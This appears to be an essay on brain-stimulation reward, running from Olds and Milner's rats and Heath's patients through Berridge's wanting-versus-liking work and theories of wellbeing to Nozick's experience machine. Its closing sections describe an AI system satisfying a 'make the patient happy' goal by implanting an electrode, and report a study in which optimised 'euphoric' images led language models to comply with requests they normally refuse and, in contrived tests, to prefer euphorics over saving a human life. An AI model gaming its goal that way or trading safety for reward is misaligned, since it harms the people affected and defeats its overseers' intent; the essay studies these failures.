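Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student, then gave the rats a lever that turned on the current. They reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The experiment used 15 male rats, each with an electrode in one part of the brain. On a typical day, a rat had three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once. A set of revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, gives these figures for four of the sites:

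| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The rats in the last row pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, so the current there was probably unpleasant. In the septal area, it was clearly a reward. The first rat that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. After half an hour he turned off the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

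### How the story grew

Later accounts are more dramatic. *From Reward to Anhedonia* dates the experiments to 1954 and describes rats that pressed up to 2,000 times an hour until they were exhausted. Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* describes some rats pressing as often as 5,000 times an hour, and for 24 hours without rest. The blog essay *On Wireheading* places Olds at Harvard and reports that the rats ignored food and water until they died.

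The high rates were recorded mostly in later work with other electrode sites. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported up to 7,000 presses an hour at the best site, in the midbrain, and frequent rates of about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus. One rat with an electrode farther forward in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, which had given such good results in 1954, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day.

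The story that rats starved themselves for brain stimulation has a basis in fact. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation over food and starved. But the rats could eat only during that hour, so the result doesn't show that a rat with food always available would starve too.

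### What the patients reported

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. In 1963 he described a man with narcolepsy who wore a box with three buttons, each connected to a different part of his brain. The man preferred the button that stimulated the septal region. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one. He sometimes pushed the button frantically to get there, and the failure left him frustrated and nervous.

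A second patient, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button connected to his thalamus, although this was not the one he enjoyed most. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope that he would.

Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man called B-19 in the reports. Heath and Charles Moan treated him to change his homosexuality. A HuffPost account rightly calls such experiments deeply unethical. B-19 could stimulate his septal area for three hours at a time, and he stimulated it 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested whenever the researchers took the device away.

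Other patients were less absorbed. One severely depressed woman told Heath that he must be hitting "some goody place". Heath later told an interviewer that people do not stimulate themselves constantly while they feel well, and that the current has a big effect only when they are depressed.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus to relieve it. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, though these often came with anxiety and didn't lead to orgasm. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

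In a later treatment, Heath used no button, so a patient's improvement could not be measured by counting presses. HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain* describes a pacemaker that stimulated the cerebellum for five minutes out of every ten. The first patient to receive one soon stopped trying to injure himself and went home, although he later became violent again.

These cases are weak evidence about what stimulation feels like in general. The patients were few and very ill, and most of what they said survives only in summaries by the doctors who operated on them. But in these reports, people did press a button very frequently for reasons other than enjoyment, such as frustration or trying to recall a memory.

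### Wanting without liking

Norgren explains that psychologists in the 1950s treated reinforcement as another word for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. If a rat pressed a lever often, they concluded that it enjoyed the result. Lever pressing was therefore a proxy for pleasure, and an electrode might make a rat press more without giving it more pleasure.

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career separating what he calls "wanting", the pull that makes an animal seek something, from "liking", the pleasure the animal gets from it. He needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on what the animal chose, so he put drops of liquid directly into rats' mouths and filmed their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

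In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without feeding tubes. But they still licked their lips normally at sugar, so they seemed to still like it even though they no longer wanted it.

Two years later, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tried the reverse by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, where current can make a well-fed rat eat greedily. The current made the rats eat without making them like the food more. They did not lick their lips more, as they should have if the food tasted better, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

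Drug experiments located the difference more precisely. In 2005, Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid into small areas of rats' nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain. In one area of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made the rats eat more and lick their lips more at sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, it only made them eat more.

In a 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge gave rats access to a metal rod that delivered a painful shock when touched. Ordinary rats touched it once or twice and then kept away. For other rats, a laser also activated cells in the central amygdala with each touch. Many of these rats returned to the rod again and again, though it is hard to argue that they enjoyed it.

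Researchers infer liking from rats' facial expressions, which are imperfect evidence of feeling, as they are in people. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks partly because he can't observe what a rat consciously feels. Still, facial expressions and choices gave conflicting results in the same animals, so at least one of them does not measure pleasure.

Berridge has suggested that B-19's electrode mainly made him want more stimulation. B-19 did report pleasure, so this may not be the whole explanation, but it fits his frantic pressing and the lack of orgasm. It also fits Olds's observations that a rat stopped pressing soon after the current went off and that a single free shock was enough to start it again. *Dopamine and Beyond* calls this the priming effect. If each shock creates the desire for the next one, a rat can press thousands of times without any press being especially pleasant.

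Priming can't explain everything that Olds saw. In his maze experiment, rats had to run to a lever at the far end to get the current. The time they took on their first run each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They were evidently running towards something they remembered. They may have remembered pleasure, or they may have learned to be attracted to the place where the current had come on.

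The number of presses is also a poor measure of pleasure for a simpler reason. Olds inferred that the pressing rate at a site depended on how much rewarding tissue surrounded the tip of the electrode. Rates of 5,000 presses an hour in the hypothalamus and 200 in the front of the brain don't show that the first was 25 times as pleasant.

### When pleasure counts as happiness

If an electrode did produce intense and lasting pleasure, whether its user was happy would depend partly on what "happiness" means. People use the word both for a state of mind and for a life that goes well. Philosophers usually call the latter wellbeing, and they have four main theories of it.

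Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For a hedonist, the source of the pleasure doesn't matter in itself, so an electrode that really produced it would make its user better off. A hedonist can still object to the electrode's other effects. The woman with the thalamic electrode lost time with her family and suffered anxiety, so she may have ended up with less pleasure overall.

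Desire-satisfaction theories, which hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, have trouble with an electrode that produces only wanting. Each press creates a desire for another press, which the next press satisfies, so on the simplest version of the theory the person benefits thousands of times an hour. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined somebody offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and to supply as much of it as you will ever crave. You would wake up every morning with a very strong desire and satisfy it at once, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit answered by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. On that version, the woman's pleas to have the device taken away count for more than her demands to have it back.

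According to life-satisfaction theories, happiness consists in judging one's life to be going well. B-19's protests are evidence that he wanted to continue the session, not that he judged his life to be going well. The objection that Hibbard accepted in 2012 also applies to these theories, because an electrode could change the judgment itself. Some philosophers therefore require the judgment to be informed and the person's own, but they must then explain which influences disqualify it.

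Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, often along with pleasure. The electrode supplies at most one item and may crowd out the others. Critics usually object that somebody has to write the list, and people disagree about what belongs on it.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick argued against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their next experiences, but while inside they would think everything was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things and not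 just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one that humans have made.

According to the argument, if pleasure were all that mattered, there would be no reason to refuse the machine. The machine is a better test than the rat's lever because it offers far more than a single sensation, so nobody can object that life inside it is monotonous.

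As Nozick expected, most people asked about his experience machine refuse at first to enter it. In a study Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of students refused. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He told participants that they had been living in the machine all along, because of a mistake, and asked whether they wanted to leave. The answers depended on what he told them about their real lives:

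| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Not described | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refuse to enter only because they value reality, a similar share should want to leave. But only 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about the life outside, while 84% refused to enter. The two studies used different people and wording, so the 30-point gap is only a rough guide. De Brigard attributes much of the refusal to status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has.

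Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger who already spent half his time in a machine. About 55% of people thought the stranger should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would enter the machine but 53% would take a pill with similar effects, which suggests that the tank and the wires put some people off.

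Hedonists have used these results to argue that the famous intuition is mostly fear of change and distrust of machines. They also point out that people may want things that don't make them better off. A mother might refuse the machine because her children need her, even if she believed she would be happier inside it. A person who has learned that illusions usually end badly may still dislike the machine's illusions, even if those wouldn't end badly.

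These replies weaken Nozick's argument without defeating it. Nearly half of the people asked about the stranger still preferred reality for him, and bias towards their own lives can't explain that. Like the lever, the surveys also record only what someone would choose, while hedonism is a claim about what is good for them.

Some defenders of engineered pleasure object to the use of rats as an example. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* complains that "pleasure-crazed rodents" have come to symbolise the whole idea, and that people who regard rats as vermin are unlikely to share their joy. It also points out that researchers use rats because ethical rules keep them from offering the treatment to depressed people. This is a fair objection to arguing from disgust, but it is less persuasive because we don't know whether the rats enjoy the stimulation.

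### The same current, different goals

An AI system told to make a patient happy might implant an electrode that produces real pleasure. It has succeeded if the people who gave it the job wanted pleasure, but if they wanted the patient's life to go well, it has only taken control of one small part of how people tell that their lives are going well. The surgery and the current are the same in both cases, so the physical actions alone can't distinguish them, as with the government inspector who presses the AI's button.

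This case is harder than the inspector's in one respect, because the designers in that case knew why they wanted the button pressed, while people who ask for happiness often can't say which of the four theories they have in mind. The surveys suggest that their answers change with the wording of the question.

Berridge's work supports a judgment that hedonists and their critics can share. If the electrode produces wanting without liking, a system that counts presses as evidence of pleasure has captured the measurement without producing pleasure, which is a failure even by a hedonist's standard. Finding this out requires facts about the brain but no theory of the good life beyond the hedonist's own. It does require knowing that pleasure was the goal, because craving would serve Parfit's drug dealer, or a company that earns money from each press, just as well as pleasure.

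### Pictures that make language models "happy"

In 2026 a similar question came up about AI systems, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* measured "functional wellbeing" in 56 models. This is how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. Iwan Williams describes the method in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The researchers gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They calculated a score for each conversation from many such choices. They also had models rate their happiness from 1 to 7 and gave them a tool for ending a conversation.

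Across 42 models, the scores and ratings had an average correlation of 0.47, so one accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The agreement was better in more capable models. Models were also more likely to end conversations that had low scores, but this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

The researchers then searched for the highest-scoring inputs, which they call euphorics. Some are texts about sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Others are images that the researchers adjusted pixel by pixel until a model strongly preferred them. People see only noise in these images, but models described kittens, hearts and, in one case, smiley faces.

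Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino (*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, 2026) that the team optimised the images only for the models' answer to a choice between A and B. The images still raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, made their writing more cheerful, and made them less likely to end a conversation. When one of several options delivered a euphoric, models came to choose it most of the time. Promising them more euphorics also made them more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

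Ren takes the agreement between measures as evidence of a single underlying state. The agreement is evidence against the simplest worry, that the images exploit a quirk in one question, because such a quirk need not have affected the other measures. But the measures are not independent, since the same network processes the image and then produces the choice, the rating and the cheerful prose. If it misidentifies noise as kittens and smiling families, all three measures could rise together.

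The researchers showed that the measures agree on ordinary conversations, but an image tuned over thousands of steps is far outside that range. The extremal form of Goodhart's law gives the most reason for doubt in this case, since a high score for a square of noise may not indicate the same thing as an equal score for a conversation about a poem.

What the scores meant before the optimisation is also uncertain. Williams argues that the results so far could reflect preferences, judgments about value, or a model playing a character who has feelings. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino something similar about the character. Williams also notes that wanting and liking involve different networks in the mammalian brain. A model that keeps choosing a euphoric is doing what Olds's rats did with the lever, and the choice alone can't show that it enjoys anything.

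*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for claims of this kind. The first is whether several measures agree, and the euphorics partly pass it. The second is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The third applies to models that developers have fine-tuned to change their functional welfare. The second test is more useful for euphorics, and animal research offers a way to run it. Researchers teach an animal that one signal means food and another means punishment, then present a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state more often treat it as the signal for punishment. Williams found that none of the three main studies of language models, including this one, had looked for such an effect.
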